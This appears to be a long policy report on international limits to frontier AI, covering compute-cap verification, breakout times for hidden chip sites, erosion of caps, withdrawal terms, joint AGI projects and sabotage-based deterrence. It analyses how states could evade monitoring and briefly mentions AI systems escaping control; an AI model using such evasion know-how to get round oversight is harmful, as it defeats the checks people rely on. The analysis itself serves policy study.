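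Opposition in Congress gives some reason to expect change. The Republicans lost ground in the midterm elections, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. But one member is far from a majority, and Congress can't make a president negotiate. A formal treaty would also need the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, including many members of both parties.

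The largest shift has come from the companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed three steps: independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Later that month, Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and concerns how companies supervise themselves, so it does little to bring a compute cap closer.

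Amodei went further on 30 November. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), he announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks and called for a federal law with mandatory testing. Hours later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed flexible limits on how far superintelligence could exceed human abilities. Industry leaders rarely ask for limits on their main product, and their support removes one likely source of opposition to a treaty. But Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during its delay, and six weeks is far shorter than a halt that might last decades.

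Amodei also wants democracies to keep their lead over China "as large as possible" so that they have room to slow down. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. These conversations were informal, but they suggest that no lead may ever feel large enough. If so, widening the lead will not bring the United States closer to slowing down, and the chip controls that widen it may make China less willing to negotiate.

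The United States may already be far enough ahead of China to make a modest first move. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work so closely. They learn from American models and methods, so an American slowdown would slow them as well. The article concludes that restricting American companies' computing power would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. In the Roussel model, by contrast, when one state pauses, its rival gets the full benefit of racing.

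If the estimate is right, the United States could slow down for a few months and speed up again if China didn't reciprocate. This would be a more convincing signal than a dialogue because the United States would be giving something up. The estimate might also make a treaty seem less urgent, since the article presents it as a reason the United States could regulate without one. The reasoning doesn't apply to a halt lasting years, because Chinese developers would eventually catch up even with nobody ahead of them to follow.

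## Whether an agreement to limit frontier AI would hold

Suppose the United States and China were both complying with a compute cap. Each would continue to comply only if it expected to catch the other cheating in time to respond. The cap would also have to keep restraining AI as methods improved, and remain in force despite countries that stayed out and any members that later wanted to leave.

### What inspectors could check

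*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into three tasks: making sure that known chips do only permitted work, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding undeclared chips.

Checking known chips is hard mainly because governments and companies won't let a rival read their code and data. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe a way around this:

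1. The owner's equipment records a cryptographic commitment for each piece of code and data it uses. This is a short string that reveals nothing about the original but won't match if the owner later changes it.
2. The owner sends the encrypted originals to a neutral data centre that both governments have helped to build and secure.
3. A program there confirms that the originals match the commitments and tests whether the work broke the rules. Both governments see only the result.

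Harack and colleagues judge that governments could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation today, but could after five years of serious effort. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) are also hopeful about the longer term. Their paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describes six largely independent ways to check compliance, three based on hardware and three on people. The table groups these and adds the physical inspections that Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

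| Method | What it could show | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras at declared sites | How many chips are there, and whether any leave | Could start at once if governments allowed access |
| Whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence work | Whether people are working on a secret project | Usable now, but nobody knows how reliable they would be |
| Devices attached to chips, which record network traffic or power use | Whether the chips did the work their owner declared | Needs months to years of development, and more to withstand a determined state |
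| Security features built into chips | A detailed log of what each chip did | Some exist; new ones would take several years to reach enough chips |

Scher and Thiergart also find that most methods need years of research, but they think closer physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if inspectors can't tell what a site is doing, they can have its power cut off. Governments could therefore enforce a cap on known chips fairly soon if they accepted losing some permitted uses of AI and let a rival's inspectors into their data centres.

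That access may be harder to accept. According to an article in the security journal War on the Rocks, solving one verification problem can make another worse. Better analysis helps inspectors detect violations, but it also lets them infer more about matters outside the agreement. If states respond by limiting what inspectors see, some doubt about compliance remains, and opponents at home can use it to demand still more inspection.

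New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. Only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors. Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking to work for now, since in the worst case members could halt production.

Koopmanschap and Barten consider undeclared chips the weakest point. The research group Epoch AI has traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, but it has located the sites that house only 15% of them, though it looked only for large ones. They guess that a fuller search would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Satellite images reliably reveal a site with at least 10,000 H100 chips or their equivalent, but smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings. The 10,000-chip threshold comes from a single analysis of public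 information, and intelligence agencies may do better. It also assumes that nobody is hiding the site. If somebody is, inspectors can't entirely rule out sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

### Detection time and breakout time

The lower members set the cap, the sooner a hidden site could break it. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare prohibit training above caps ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The table shows how long a hidden site would take to reach the cap with its chips running at half their theoretical speed.

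| Hidden H100 chips | Cap of 10²⁴ FLOP | Cap of 10²⁵ FLOP | Cap of 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23 days | 8 months | 64 years |
| 10,000 | 2 days | 23 days | 6 years |
| 100,000 | 6 hours | 2 days | 8 months |

Inspectors would be unlikely to find a hidden site within two days. But exceeding a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP wouldn't in itself give a state an advantage, because companies have already trained much larger systems. Breakout time would therefore be longer, but nobody knows how far a cheater would have to surpass those systems to gain a decisive advantage.

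In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Gan models how breakout time might change during a pause. In the model, two countries stop improving their AI when one is six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumes, it needs 12 months to catch up, because it had been getting 81% of its progress by learning from the leader and has less to learn as the gap closes.

Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a country that cheats later can move faster. In Gan's example, computing power doubles every six months, and the catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. If the leader needed ten months to detect cheating and restart its own programme, it would be safe at the start of the pause but not a year later. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up, even at the start.

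Gan then asks how much monitoring would deter cheating. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if the other doesn't notice in time and 1 if it does, so a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to deter cheating. Maintaining that chance costs more as the catch-up time shrinks, and after 18.9 months the necessary monitoring would cost more than a country gains from the agreement. Halving the price of monitoring would delay this point to 31.8 months, while doubling it would rule out any agreement from the start.

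Gan made these numbers up to illustrate the mechanism, so they don't predict how long a real pause would last. They do show that deterrence is a weak guarantee. A government that cheated despite a 32% chance of detection would succeed 68% of the time. In the same example, even the most monitoring that the countries would pay for would have only about a 49% chance of catching a cheater in time at the start of the pause. Those odds might satisfy a government worried about losing some trade, but probably not one worried about its survival.

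Other states have to detect cheating before breakout because later punishment can't deter a state that expects cheating to give it a permanent advantage, as the compliance formula showed. A state with a decisive lead in AI might no longer need the others' cooperation and might be able to stop them from retaliating.

A threat to respond before breakout is more believable than the threats in the repeated games where both sides would prefer to overlook cheating. In Gan's example, a country that discovers cheating in time gets a payoff of 1 if it restarts its own programme and 0.6 if it waits, so it would want to carry out the threat.

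It is less certain that a secret lead would be permanent. In Gan's example, the follower would overtake a leader that noticed nothing for three years. But the leader's research is so much faster that it would still be first to reach the most advanced AI in the model, less than four months after restarting. A breakout would be decisive only if the cheater could use a temporary lead at once, for example to disable the other side's AI programme. It is unknown whether the cheater could do this, but a government can't safely rule it out.

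Designers can also try to lengthen breakout time. The essay *AI breakout time* cites the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a precedent. That deal limited Iran's uranium and centrifuges so that it would need about a year to make enough material for a bomb. The essay argues that the deal collapsed for political reasons that had little to do with breakout time. This is fair, since the United States left in 2018 while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. But the withdrawal also shows that a long breakout time doesn't protect an agreement from a member that openly leaves.

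Scher and colleagues concede that allowing AI chips to exist may make breakout time too short. If members dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues would keep the chips so that people can continue using existing AI. Limiting the total number of chips would be less drastic than dismantling them. In Gan's model, the catch-up time shrinks only because computing power grows, so fixing the number of chips would stop it from shrinking. Cheaters could still find better methods.

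### How fast a fixed cap would erode

If algorithms become *g* times more efficient each year, a fixed cap on computation permits *g*ᵗ times as much effective computation after *t* years. The last column below shows how many years it would be before a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could achieve what takes 10²⁷ FLOP today.

| Yearly gain (*g*) | Effective computation after 2 years | After 5 years | Years until a thousandfold gain |
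|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.3 times | 7.6 times | 17 |
| 3 | 9 times | 243 times | 6.3 |
| 6 | 36 times | 7,776 times | 3.9 |
| 9 | 81 times | 59,049 times | 3.1 |
| 40 | 1,600 times | 102 million times | 1.9 |

Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate of 3 for algorithmic progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which relates models' capabilities to the computation used to train them, gives a central estimate of 6, and a second calculation in the same paper gives 9, with a range from 3 to 40. Much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how much extra computation alone improves capability, since any improvement that computation doesn't explain counts as algorithmic progress. With a range this wide, negotiators couldn't tell whether a cap would lose most of its effect in two years or in six.

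A cap could also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers could no longer test ideas in very large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) provides some support for this, finding that efficiency gains depend heavily on the scale of training. At about 10¹⁵ FLOP, all the innovations it tested made training only about eight times more efficient than with an older design. Allowing for larger scales, it estimates a total gain of about 3,360 times over roughly a decade. A developer that could train only small systems would therefore have gained much less from the same ideas.

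But a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is a billion times larger than those small runs, and developers were training leading models at around that scale only a few years ago. Most of the past gains would have been available under it. Existing AI systems could also help researchers find better methods without any large training run. The cap would probably slow progress, but nobody has measured by how much. If it cut the yearly gain from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.5, a thousandfold gain would take 17 years instead of six. That would greatly help a ten-year treaty, but it would not be enough for a halt that might last several decades.

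The smooth growth in the table also leaves out sudden jumps like the transformer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer. A cap might therefore seem secure for years and then become much less effective when one new method appears.

Members could respond by lowering the cap every year, but they would also have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips. The draft by Scher and colleagues exempts clusters of up to 16 H100s. To stop exempt clusters from becoming more capable, members would have to reduce the limit to a single chip after about two and a half years if *g* is 3, or a year and a half if *g* is 6. Soon afterwards they would have to monitor ordinary consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

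This is why their draft also restricts research. They think the restrictions could be enforced because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would also look for unapproved methods in the training runs that members still allow. These checks seem much weaker than the checks on chips, since a new idea doesn't need a building or power supply. They would probably work better against a large programme than against a few people who kept an important discovery secret.

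### Countries, models and methods outside the cap

Erosion also makes countries outside the agreement more dangerous. Suppose a country has only 1% of the computing power it would need today to build a system the members fear. If *g* is 3, it will have enough after about four years without buying another chip. Members could refuse to sell it new chips, but they couldn't easily stop it from learning about new methods or hiring researchers from member countries who disliked the restrictions there. Export controls would therefore delay the country, but members would eventually have to persuade it to join or be ready to use sanctions or force.

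A cap on new training has little effect on models that developers have already released with open weights, which anyone can download. The open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B each took four or five times as much training compute as Scher's cap would allow, and members can't recall every copy. The draft prohibits more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model, but an exempt cluster of 16 H100s could do that much in about five months. Members could still prevent the release of more capable models, so an earlier agreement would leave fewer capable models beyond their control.

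New methods may also improve a model after training. Scher and colleagues point to systems that produce better answers by doing more computation when people use them. If this became the main source of progress, a limit on training would not cover it, and inspectors would have to monitor how people used their chips. Harack and his co-authors try to account for such changes by assuming that algorithms will improve rapidly and that developers will be able to spread training across many small data centres. They still think verification is possible, but only after governments have built much of the equipment it needs.

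### When members could relax the limits or leave

Finke proposes four criteria for judging the conditions under which an agreement would relax its limits. A condition should track whether the risk has really fallen, and members should be able to tell when they have met it. It should also leave members enough control over their own policy and resemble conditions that have worked in other treaties. Finke gives the most weight to the first criterion and the least to the last.

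These criteria conflict. A fixed date is easy to verify but unrelated to the level of risk. Progress in safety research is more relevant, but experts don't agree on how much would be enough. Scher and his co-authors suggest requiring, among other things, that the field of AI alignment have a record of solving its problems over several years. Finke also considers requiring a period without serious AI accidents. But people who wanted to keep the limits could cause accidents on purpose, and a safe record with restricted systems might be little evidence that more powerful ones are safe.

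Finke proposes capping training immediately and choosing the conditions for relaxing the cap later. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organization would propose those conditions. If the members couldn't agree on them by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. Any member could leave earlier because of extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice.

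Finke recognizes that a known end date invites preparation for a race. If AI companies expected the limits to lapse, they could spend the last year or two building data centres and planning large training runs without breaking the cap. If computing power kept doubling every six months, as in Gan's example, the stock of chips would grow 1,024-fold in five years. If algorithms also improved threefold each year, developers would have about 249,000 times more effective computation when the cap expired than five years earlier. Demand for chips would probably grow more slowly under a cap, but even a small fraction of that increase could produce a very abrupt jump in capability.

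A fixed end date gives members less reason to cheat in secret. In Gan's model, a late cheater can't overtake the leader if the pause ends before the cheater catches up, because the leader will restart on schedule whether or not it has noticed the cheating. The main danger of a fixed term is therefore lawful preparation, which inspectors would see but have no authority to stop.

Limits on chip production would reduce this danger, as would raising the cap in small steps. Finke expects gradual increases once members have agreed on conditions, but members would need a similar schedule in case they failed to agree. Finke's rule that the cap ends unless members agree to extend it also favours any state that wants to race, because that state can end the cap by refusing an extension. If the cap instead continued until members agreed to relax it, such a state would have to withdraw openly. Some governments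 might refuse to join on those terms, so a five-year agreement that ends gradually may be better if the alternative is no agreement.

The four months' notice has a different weakness. Finke derives it from a case in which an outsider acquires enough chips to match the members and starts to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to leave the agreement and stay ahead. Four months is at the 28th percentile of notice periods among the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed, so most of them require longer notice.

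A departing member would already have chips and data centres, so it could prepare a training run during the notice period and start it on the day its obligations ended. The other members would at least know about the withdrawal and could prepare too. Negotiators could require longer notice from the first member to leave and shorter notice from members leaving in response to it or to an outsider. The other members would then have more time to persuade the first to stay, and could still leave quickly if they failed.

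Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no country outside the agreement could develop frontier AI. Without the clause, leaving would be less legitimate but still possible, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sometimes lets states withdraw after a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke thinks an outsider's chance to overtake the members might qualify. But the rule covers only changes that the parties did not foresee, so it would not cover this one if the negotiators had read Finke.

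### What could make the agreement stronger

Support for the agreement could also grow over time. Baker and colleagues point out that the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led to deep and fairly quick international cooperation. A serious AI accident, or an experiment that clearly showed a system escaping control, might similarly convince members that racing was too dangerous. But if the cap prevented such accidents, people might conclude that the danger had been exaggerated. The cap's supporters would then need evidence of the danger from research on the systems that members still allowed.

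Safety research could directly help an agreement hold. In Gan's example, if both countries make a verified commitment to do the same amount of safety research, cooperation becomes more valuable to each, and the period in which they would pay for enough monitoring grows from 18.9 to 25.5 months. Cheaper monitoring would help even more, so governments have a reason to start developing it before they have an agreement. The American think tank IFP recommends a consortium of government and industry to test verification technology and build a fully verifiable data centre. This work would be useful even if the first agreement were much weaker than a cap.

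A shared inspection body could make it easier to act on suspicious findings. AMC Insights (2026), from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, observes that states have tended not to demand special inspections of suspected violators backed by a great power. It proposes that unusual patterns in data such as power use and chip exports should trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. This could matter a great deal if a close ally of the United States or China came under suspicion. It would not settle what to do if either country itself refused to admit the inspectors.

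Scher and Thiergart suggest that developers could make cheating harder by training AI systems to refuse to help anyone violate an international agreement. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of work, but may be extremely difficult for more advanced ones. A government running a secret project could train its own system without this restriction, so the method would be most useful against companies and small groups that relied on other people's models.

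Domestic support may decide whether members leave the agreement when its terms allow them to. Companies that had given up larger training runs would want their rivals held to the same limits, and inspectors and safety researchers would depend on the agreement for their jobs. Chip makers and investors who expected to profit from larger systems would press to end it, and if the agreement had a fixed expiry date, they could time their efforts around it. Supporters could make the limits harder to abandon by writing them into national law. If an American president then left the agreement, companies still could not exceed the limits until Congress repealed them.

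## An international AI agency, a joint project and mutual deterrence

Governments that reject a compute cap could still try to manage frontier AI together. They could ask an international agency to study or inspect AI systems, or build advanced AI jointly. If they agreed on nothing, fear of sabotage might restrain them.

### Agencies that advise or inspect

The United Nations already has an advisory body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026 over American objections. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July, days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance was scheduled to begin in Geneva, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Its first full assessment is due in 2027, according to Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing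 Human Understanding and Regulation*.

Neither body can compel anyone to act. The Dialogue is a forum for governments, and the panel's role is scientific rather than regulatory, as Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* explains. The panel called for stronger independent evaluation and common standards. It also said that governments need evidence before they regulate, but may find it is too late to act once the evidence is clear. More than 40 frameworks and guidelines for governing AI already exist, but people rarely test whether they work, according to WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026).

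Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the bargaining behind the panel in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Governments couldn't agree on detailed operating principles, so they adopted a vague resolution that doesn't explain how the panel should settle its procedures. Developing countries wanted governments to have some say in running the panel, but richer countries opposed any channel for government influence.

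In the older climate panel, the IPCC, governments help to choose the questions, review drafts and approve summaries, and each round of reports takes six or seven years. The AI panel is independent of governments, so it is faster and will report every year, which suits the subject much better. But a government can't easily disown an IPCC summary it has approved, and no government will have approved the AI panel's findings, so they may be easier to ignore.

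National AI safety institutes know more about particular systems, because some companies let them test models before release. Nine countries and the European Union formed a network of these institutes in November 2024 and have since run joint tests. China is not a member. An institute usually needs the developer's permission to test a model and can't block its release. The American institute stayed in the network after Donald Trump returned to office, but in December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and now describes its work as measurement, evaluation and science.

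Supporters of weak bodies often hope that governments will strengthen them later. The most encouraging precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which at its founding in 1957 could inspect only what states or their suppliers placed under its supervision. Its powers grew under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and again after inspectors discovered Iraq's secret nuclear programme. The IPCC, by contrast, has informed several treaties since 1988 but has never gained power over governments. Oweke writes that its reports have become harder to approve as climate change has become more politicized.

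The nuclear agency grew stronger because governments feared that more countries would build the bomb, and because countries selling reactors and fuel could insist on inspections, as countries that make AI chips could now. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty never required the five recognized nuclear powers to accept the same inspections as everyone else. An AI inspectorate would have to start with the leading powers. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*.

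*Towards a Global Agency for Governing Artificial General Intelligence* proposes a much stronger body, backed by the UN, the engineers' association IEEE, a coalition of governments and private companies. The ten challenges it lists include international cooperation, resistance from companies and the centralization of power. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) concludes from the history of international organizations that even an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency could take many years or decades to develop.

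The existing bodies will probably survive, since no government gains much by leaving them. They are more likely to become the sort of "zombie" Gray found among economic organizations than to dissolve. Still, they don't seem to make a stronger agency less likely, unless governments use them as an excuse to do nothing more. Their tests and reports could also help persuade leaders of the danger, and the more ambitious proposals require leaders to be persuaded.

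### A CERN for AI

Under proposals for a "CERN for AI", member governments would jointly fund and run a laboratory for advanced AI, modelled on the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Bostrom thinks it might appeal to several great powers and spread the benefits more fairly than a purely American project. But it would need enormous public funding and a new legal structure, and it might not keep up with private companies.

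A joint AGI laboratory would differ from CERN most in its need for secrecy. CERN publishes its results, so a country that leaves takes no secrets with it. An AGI laboratory would have to protect its models and methods while employing staff from many countries. A departing member could recall researchers who knew how the systems worked, and they would keep that knowledge regardless of any exit clause.

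CERN gives each member state one vote. Under the same rule, no member of a joint AI laboratory could control it through votes alone, but the United States would have to share its lead with countries that could outvote it. The laboratory also wouldn't stop companies or governments from running rival projects. Members would have to agree to ban those, which would be about as hard to negotiate as a compute cap. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares a joint project to the Baruch Plan and observes that it has attracted less interest from policymakers than a national one.

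### An Intelsat for AGI

The research organization Forethought prefers a model that gives the leading country more control, based on Intelsat, the intergovernmental body that built a global network of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States and its allies signed the first agreements in 1964, two years after Congress authorized the project. The network covered the world by 1969.

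The United States began with about 60% of the votes in Intelsat, but needed some allied support for important decisions. It got these favourable terms quickly by promising to renegotiate them. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so the allies could look forward to a better deal. The permanent agreements of 1973 capped the American share at 40%. Governments privatized Intelsat in 2001, after competitors had appeared and the Cold War had ended.

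Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this model. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Other countries, including China, could join, and the plan leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely. Members would ban frontier training outside the project. The project would hire one or more existing companies to build AGI and eventually superintelligence.

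The American government would have to share major decisions and accept that half of the project's data centres would be on foreign soil. American companies would lose the right to compete at the frontier. The allies would help pay for the project and give up independent frontier programmes. In return, the United States would share its costs and secure its supply of chips. Allies that make essential equipment could also threaten to withhold it if the United States went ahead alone.

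Forethought admits that many of these demands are far outside current politics, but thinks governments might behave very differently if they believed superintelligence was close. The United States would probably accept the plan more readily than a halt, because the plan would give it a large say in a monopoly on AGI. For the same reason, China may prefer to keep its own programme. The draft would exclude countries that refused its rules from AI-related trade, which could intensify the race instead of ending it.

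A country that left would lose access to the project's chips and AI systems, but it might still know enough to start its own programme. The project would encrypt its model weights, the numbers that make a trained system work, and divide them among the nine founders, at least six of whom would have to agree to unlock them. This would protect stored copies better than it would protect research methods, which the contractors' staff would have to know.

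Bostrom describes a precedent for a host country excluding its partner once a joint project succeeds. Britain helped the United States build the atomic bomb under wartime agreements that promised full cooperation afterwards, but the United States ended the cooperation with the McMahon Act in 1946. Britain then built its own bomb at great expense.

Forethought tries to prevent the host from doing this again. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other founders 15%. Countries in good standing would receive 10%, and other members and companies could buy the remaining 23%, though companies would get no votes.

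The draft treaty in the plan's appendix mentions the two-thirds vote but omits the second condition, the founders' separate agreement. If companies bought the whole 23% and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, enough to make every major decision alone. Drafters could easily fix this by restoring the second condition.

Another safeguard, giving leaders of all the founding members access to kill switches for the data centres, is harder to design. If any one of the nine could shut the project down, and each had an independent 2% chance of doing so in a given year, there would be a shutdown about one year in six. Requiring six founders to act together would almost remove this risk, but a host that wanted to seize the project could then block a shutdown if just three others refused to act.

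The biggest threat to the plan's stability is its timetable. Under the draft, permanent terms could come as late as five years after AGI arrives, with a final deadline of 2045. Intelsat's members could safely postpone their bargain because they expected American dominance to decline. AGI might instead increase that dominance, leaving the host little reason to make concessions. Forethought's study of Intelsat recognizes that growing dominance could make the United States less willing to trade later influence for early control. It also leaves open whether anyone could enforce the members' commitments once one of them had a decisive advantage.

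### Shares in the existing companies

In Bostrom's Open Global Investment model, companies would keep developing AGI under government regulation, but people and governments around the world could buy shares in them. Even rivals of the host country could invest, perhaps up to 20% per country. The model needs no new international organization. Bostrom leaves open whether there should be one leading company or several.

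In the American version, the US government would promise not to nationalize the companies, impose special punitive taxes on them or force foreigners to sell their shares. It might badly want those powers as AGI approached. The companies would have to admit more outside investors, though their founders could keep control. In Bostrom's illustration, founders who owned 1% of the shares would have about 91% of the votes if each of their shares carried 1,000 votes and each of the public's carried one. Bostrom would rather distribute both votes and profits widely.

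The model is much easier to reach than a joint project because, as Bostrom points out, present arrangements already approximate it. It also copes well with members leaving, since a shareholder who sells takes money rather than technical knowledge, and someone else buys the shares. But shareholding alone wouldn't end the race. Bostrom accepts that the chance to invest isn't currently enough to make America's rivals give up their own programmes, though it might make those programmes less urgent.

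Bostrom thinks property rights could bind the United States better than a treaty could. Congress can override a treaty in American law by passing a later statute, but the Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property. Foreign shareholders can sue in American courts, and influential American shareholders would also have money at stake. The argument is persuasive for ordinary commercial disputes.

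With superintelligence, however, a government could seize the leading company, pay every shareholder the full market price and still control a technology that threatened the shareholders' countries. Bostrom acknowledges that American governments have frozen or seized foreign assets during security crises. He suggests placing data centres abroad and giving several countries keys that could jointly shut them down. These measures address the danger directly, but the United States would have to agree to them, which removes some of the advantage Bostrom's model has over Forethought's.

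### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think that states may restrain one another without sharing anything. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. If a state tried to use AI to dominate its rivals, or seemed likely to lose control of it, another state would disable the project. The rival could respond in increasingly severe ways:

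1. Spy on the developers.
2. Secretly damage the project, for example by corrupting its data or making its chips fail.
3. Openly attack data centres or power plants with cyberweapons.
4. Attack them physically.
5. Threaten or attack targets unrelated to AI.

They argue that no state could reliably protect such a project. Missiles can reach data centres above ground. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and could raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and it would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers. They conclude that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, and that it can stabilize relations without lengthy negotiations as long as states recognize their situation.

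If they are right, nobody has to work out how to reach this regime. But the ability to sabotage a rival deters it only if the rival expects an attack and gives up its project for that reason. American companies have said publicly that they aim to build superintelligence, and no government has announced that it would attack them for it. States may have the means for MAIM but not yet the shared expectations it requires. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is more cautious, saying that a regime of this kind "may be a default" if sabotage is easy enough. It adds that threats alone might restrain states, or that states might carry out repeated attacks.

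Mutual deterrence over AI also resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. Suppose that, compared with not trying, a state gains *G* if its project succeeds and loses *K* if a rival sabotages it. The threat of sabotage deters the state only if the chance of timely sabotage is at least G/(G + K).

| Gain from success compared with loss from sabotage | Chance of sabotage needed to deter |
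|---|---|
| One-hundredth as large | 1% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 10 times as large | 91% |
| 100 times as large | 99% |

Nuclear war belongs near the top of the table because it would be so destructive that even a small chance of retaliation can deter an attack. A state loses far less if its AI project is sabotaged, and it can rebuild and try again, while superintelligence might give it enormous power. If sabotage had a 91% chance of stopping each attempt, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of seven attempts succeeded would be about 48%.

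Hendrycks and colleagues do allow for harsher threats, including against targets unrelated to AI. These would raise *K* and make deterrence easier, but they would also bring the parties closer to an ordinary war.

### Whether the standoff would hold

A state has to discover a dangerous project before it can sabotage it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this to be fairly easy, because one unknown flaw in a phone or workplace messaging software would be enough to spy on most AI companies. Yet they reject a moratorium partly because nobody could verify it. The two claims are hard to reconcile, since spies who could find a project in time to sabotage it could also report a treaty breach.

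Their partial answer is that treaties fail without a threat of force, and that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. Deterrence might also need less information than a compute cap, because states would have to find only the most dangerous projects. But mistakes would do more harm. Suppose that one large project in 20 is truly dangerous, and that intelligence agencies flag 90% of the dangerous projects and 5% of the others. Only about 49% of the flagged projects would be dangerous, so a state that attacked them all would be wrong about half the time.

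States would also need to roughly agree on what justifies an attack. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but AI systems improve gradually, and one data centre can both serve ordinary customers and train a dangerous model. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. Companies are automating that research bit by bit, so governments might disagree for months about whether a rival's recursion had begun.

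Their remedy is for states to explain in advance how they would respond, and to use inspections to tell destabilizing projects from acceptable ones. Future AI inspectors might examine a site and report only whether it complied, without revealing its secrets. These measures would make the regime safer but harder to reach, because states would have to negotiate over access and definitions, as they would for a treaty.

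To limit escalation, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend developing better cyberweapons, so that nobody has to use missiles, and building data centres far from cities. An attack would then kill fewer people, but that might make leaders quicker to order one. The target might also retaliate in kind, and the regime has no rule for when either side should stop.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) count preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race. They think that carefully designed deterrence might be an alternative, but that it would probably be temporary, could escalate, and requires governments to share certain beliefs. Cooperation seems better to them because it brings further benefits.

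MAIM's need for shared beliefs could be a serious weakness. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the first state to build AGI could really dominate the others. A government that agreed with them would have less reason to risk a war over a rival's lead, though it might still fear losing control of AI. If its rival knew this, the threat of sabotage would deter the rival much less. MAIM works best when every government thinks superintelligence would be decisive, which is also when winning the race looks most attractive.

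Hendrycks and colleagues propose supporting the standoff with formal understandings that no state will fortify its data centres, and cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as a model. But the United States withdrew from that treaty, which shows that a state can agree to remain vulnerable and later change its mind.

They don't expect the standoff to last for decades. They think it should delay superintelligence and give states a reason to accept more transparency, so it has to hold only until states can verify a better arrangement. That is more achievable than permanent stability. In Rawls's terms, though, the standoff would be a *modus vivendi*. Each state would hold back because it expected sabotage, and might stop holding back once it could hide or defend its project.

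### The regimes compared

The table assumes the governments in power at the end of 2026 and the verification methods they have now. Each regime is judged by how long it would need to last to serve its purpose.

| Regime | Could governments reach it? | Would it last? |
|---|---|---|
| Decades-long halt under a low compute cap | Very unlikely: the US government rejects limits, and both leading powers would have to stop racing | Doubtful: better methods would erode the cap, and bans on research are hard to enforce |
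| Five-year compute cap | Unlikely, but easier than a long halt because members commit themselves for less time | Possibly for most of the term, if members accepted intrusive inspection; companies would prepare to race when it ended |
| UN panel and network of national institutes | Already in place, because they ask little of governments | Probably, since leaving brings little benefit, but their influence may remain small |
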